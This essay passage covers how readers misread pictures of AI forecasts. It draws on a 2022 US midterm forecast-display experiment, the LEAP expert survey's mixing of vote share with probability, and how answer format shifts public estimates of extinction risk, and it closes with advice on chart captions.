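Readers can misread pictures of AI futures in two ways. A shaded band around a forecast of AI's impact gets wider towards 2040 because forecasters know less about 2040, but a reader could think the impact will be larger. A detailed story such as *AI 2027* describes one possible future out of thousands, and a reader who finds their own job or country in it may give that future too much weight.

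### Four displays of the same elections

Bus passengers don't usually mind which number is right as long as it is accurate. Voters do mind, and so do many people who read forecasts about AI. Yang and colleagues studied voters during the 2022 US midterms by building a website with forecasts for state governor elections. The site randomly gave each participant one of four displays:

- a single dotplot of 100 dots, with one party's wins on the left and the other's on the right
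- two overlapping dotplots, one for each candidate
- two shaded bars, showing the range of votes each candidate might get
- an animated board, like the one in the television game Plinko, on which balls bounce off pegs and pile up into a dotplot.

Every display was based on a statistical model that used polls to simulate 20,000 outcomes. On 27 October, for example, the model gave the Republican Brian Kemp a 73% chance of winning in Georgia, so 73 of the 100 dots showed him winning.

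The first survey had 1,327 participants, nearly all from 15 states with uncertain races. Of these, 1,020 looked at the forecast for their state before the polls closed, and 884 returned after the results. They rated their emotions, their trust in the forecasts and their intention to take part in politics on scales from 1 to 7.

People rated forecasts 0.50 points higher on qualities such as accuracy and fairness after seeing a forecast of a Democratic win, and 0.82 points higher after seeing a forecast of a Republican win. A predicted Democratic win also raised positive emotions by 0.35 points and lowered negative ones by 0.30, while a predicted Republican win left negative emotions almost unchanged.

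These are before-and-after comparisons. Everyone in the experiment saw a forecast, so there was no control group, and the first survey asked about election forecasts in general. The differences between the four displays are better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to displays.

The shaded bars generally had the strongest effects. In one comparison, people who saw them rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher than people who saw the single dotplot, with a plausible range of 0.31 to 1.30. This may be because two overlapping bars make a race look closer than 100 dots do, even when both show the same forecast. In their written explanations, 29% of people who saw the bars mentioned that individual votes matter in a close race, compared with 11% of those who saw the single dotplot.

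The experiment measured whether people intended to vote, not whether they did. Many wrote that they would vote regardless of any forecast. The participants were also unusually engaged, since 77% of those who finished the study reported voting, against a general turnout of 46%.

The single dotplot was one of the clearer displays, but it produced large differences between Democrats and Republicans in emotion and trust. The double dotplot seemed to confuse the most people and produced smaller differences. Yang and colleagues suggest that people connect a clear, concrete picture more strongly with what they already believe. If so, making a picture of AI futures easier to understand won't necessarily make its readers' reactions more alike.

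The animated board made people feel the most positive, but 32 of the 278 responses from people who saw it before the election described it as unscientific, random or irrelevant to elections. The bouncing balls were meant to convey uncertainty, but some viewers apparently took them as a sign that the forecasters were guessing.

### What carries over to AI

The misreadings are the results most likely to carry over to charts of AI futures, because they are mistakes about what a mark means, and those charts use the same dots, bars and widening bands. Readers who mistake the width of a forecast cone for the size of the storm may make a similar mistake with a widening band on an AI chart.

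The benefits of good displays may only partly carry over to AI forecasts. A bus passenger can check over many trips whether events with a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time. The election model used real polls, and its final forecasts picked the winner in 32 of 33 states. The invented forecaster's grid of 100 squares only shows percentages she chose herself. Counting the squares helps a reader understand that she gives an AI catastrophe an 18% chance, but it is no evidence that 18% is right. Drawing her percentages as dots may even make her opinion look like the output of a simulation.

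Trust would also develop differently. After the elections, trust rose by another 0.82 points where the predicted winner won, and the most common reason people gave was that the forecast had matched the result. In Nevada, where the predicted winner lost, trust was 0.28 points lower than the researchers estimated it would have been after a correct forecast. People judged the forecast by who won, but one upset can't show that a probability was wrong, because three in ten predictions made with an accurate 70% chance should fail.

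Nobody can make even this crude check on a forecast for 2100 until it is too late to be useful. Before election day, people's most common reason for trusting a forecast was that it agreed with what they already knew or believed (25% of responses). Only 6% of responses mentioned scientific methods. Readers of long-range AI forecasts will probably have to rely on their existing beliefs for much longer than those voters did.

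The emotional effects are harder to generalise to AI forecasts. They depended on which party was ahead, and Yang and colleagues don't know whether they would recur even in other US elections. Views on AI may not divide people the way party does.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Before the midterms experiment, Yang and colleagues interviewed 13 people about ten prototype displays. Twelve of the 13 wrongly thought that marks such as dots represented real things, including votes, districts and polls. *The Backstory to "Swaying the Public"* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that readers also confused a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote. In one of the paper's illustrations, a candidate whose most likely vote share is 54% has a 74% chance of winning.

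The researchers who run LEAP, the expert panel that also answered the TRS question, made a similar mistake in reporting their own results. In November 2025 they announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. They reported 28% for a "slow" scenario, which left 49% for a "moderate" one.

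But as Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The 23% was therefore the average expert's prediction of a vote share, not a probability. Bouchard compared this with a forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of becoming president.

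Three experts with very different beliefs could all answer 23%:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the panel to agree and be right | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Expects the panel to be divided | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Is sure progress won't be rapid | 0% | Not needed | 23% | 23% |

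The second expert's answer is (5% × 80%) + (95% × 20%), or 23%. The announcement described only the first expert's beliefs correctly.

Conversely, an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the same divided panel should predict an average vote share of (23% × 80%) + (77% × 20%), or about 34%, if the scoring rule penalises the square of the error. If it penalises the size of the error instead, the best prediction is 20%, because the expert considers that vote share 77% likely.

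The blogger titotal, who took up Bouchard's criticism, doubted that panelists would do this arithmetic during a long survey. Many probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, as one superforecaster later admitted doing. If so, the published average mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them.

Bouchard also objected that the first reports left out the words "best match". Panelists were choosing the closest of three scenarios, not necessarily one they expected to happen in full, so those who expected AI to hardly improve at all would also have had to choose "slow". Bouchard's other objection was that the slow scenario was itself ambitious. In it, by the end of 2030, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would have taken an experienced person eight hours in 2025, and household robots make coffee in some modern homes. Bouchard worried that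 calling this "slow" would raise panelists' expectations. Measuring that effect would require giving other panelists a different version of the question.

One of the report's authors replied under Bouchard's post, noting that such posts are not official positions of the institute. The author agreed to add "best match" to the results but defended most of the design, arguing that three scenarios kept the question manageable, that other questions such as the TRS covered a wider range of futures, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author also defended calling the results probabilities, saying that the question relied on the panel's collective judgement to decide which scenario had come true.

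That method lets the institute count the panel's votes and reward accurate predictions, whereas nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the institute's researchers, describes how an earlier tournament handled the same problem. Participants gave their own probability for each long-run risk and separately predicted what other groups would say. The tournament's report focused on the participants' own probabilities, but LEAP's three-scenario question asked only for the prediction about others.

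By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. In the report's new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Bouchard credited titotal with helping to persuade the institute. For future surveys, titotal suggested asking panelists for their own probabilities and including at least one question that researchers can score.

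The correction makes the sentence accurate but much less useful for drawing a picture. A bar divided into 28%, 49% and 23% would still look like a probability distribution over three futures. It would need a label such as "expected share of panelists' votes", and even then it couldn't show how likely any expert thought rapid progress was.

### One in 50 or one in 30 million

Even when a question plainly asks for a probability, people's answers can depend on how they have to write them. Karger describes the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. The researchers also surveyed a comparison group of 912 college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific.

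These members of the public first gave percentages. In a follow-up survey, they saw about ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Median percentage | Median "1 in X" answer after the examples | Reduction |
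|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |

The public's percentages had looked reassuring because they fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts. The second set of answers suggests that this agreement meant little. Changing the survey moved the public's median by a factor of 600,000, while the superforecasters and experts differed about tenfold on extinction from AI, a gap that people had treated as a serious disagreement.

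The researchers introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show that the format alone lowers people's estimates. Testing the two changes separately would take four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (with or without). In a later survey, the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger said these people may have been badly calibrated, or may have been trying to express that the risk was very low.

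People can also use large numbers to express low concern. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at around 15%. Someone who thinks "unlikely, but possible" may say 15%, 2% or 1 in a million, depending on which numbers they are shown.

Examples can improve an estimate too. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger thought was right. This was one guess by one person, and it could be checked against a known death rate. Nobody can check which of the public's two answers about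 extinction from AI was closer to the truth.

At the time of the interview, the researchers had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. People who have thought about a risk for years may be harder to sway, but their percentages could still change with the format.

A picture's scale can therefore affect the data as well as their appearance. A slider that moves in steps of one percentage point turns 1 in 30 million into either 0% or 1%. A logarithmic scale could show both 2% and 1 in 30 million, which are nearly six tenfold steps apart. But labels on it such as "1 in a million" might influence users much as the examples did, so the scale's maker should test more than one version before collecting forecasts with it.

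### What a caption must state

Readers may miss explanations that are separate from the picture. On the midterms website, partial records of mouse movements suggested that more than 60% of participants may never have scrolled down to the explanation of how the forecasts worked. The most important information therefore belongs on the picture, where a screenshot will also capture it. Wynne and Derr, for example, included their doubts about their extinction line in the article but not on the chart.

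The caption should define the event exactly. LEAP's original headline was about rapid progress, an event the question hadn't covered. "AI catastrophe" is no better unless readers know whether it means extinction or a wider range of disasters, and whether AI has to be the cause.

Most pictures need to show both the deadline for the event and the date of the forecast. A probability for 2040 estimated in summer 2025 may be out of date a year later, as the second round of LEAP's impact question showed.

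Readers also need to know whether a probability is one person's belief, the mean or median of a group, or the output of a model. If the number is a share of people, the caption should say so. For very small probabilities, the caption should also state whether people answered in percentages or as "1 in X", and which examples they saw.

Finally, the caption must explain what one mark represents. Similar marks have several meanings in the pictures described so far:

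| Picture | What one mark represents | What more marks of one kind mean |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 100 squares | One percentage point of probability | The outcome is more likely |
| Silver's chart of impact and desirability | A share of Silver's probability | He thinks the combination is more likely |
| Yang and colleagues' dotplots | One of 100 possible election outcomes | The result is more likely |
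| Grace and colleagues' 800 bars | One researcher's answers | More researchers gave similar answers |
| Globaia's map | One imagined future | Globaia listed more futures of that kind |
| MIT's scatterplot | One risk, which can occur alongside others | The study included more risks of that kind |

After the interviews, Yang and colleagues added notes to their displays, such as one explaining that each dot was one election outcome. They consider detailed notes a good way to remove ambiguity. But all four displays in the main experiment had notes, so the experiment didn't measure how many misreadings the notes prevented.

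A caption for the invented forecaster's grid might read: "Each square is one percentage point of one forecaster's probability, as of January 2026. The six left-hand columns are futures in which transformative AI arrives by 2050. Red squares are futures that are catastrophic by 2100, whatever the cause." Her table gives no date for judging the outcome, so she would have to choose one to write the last sentence.

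A map that names scenarios but gives no probabilities needs a different note: "Each dot is an example of a possible future. The number of dots in an area does not show how likely those futures are."
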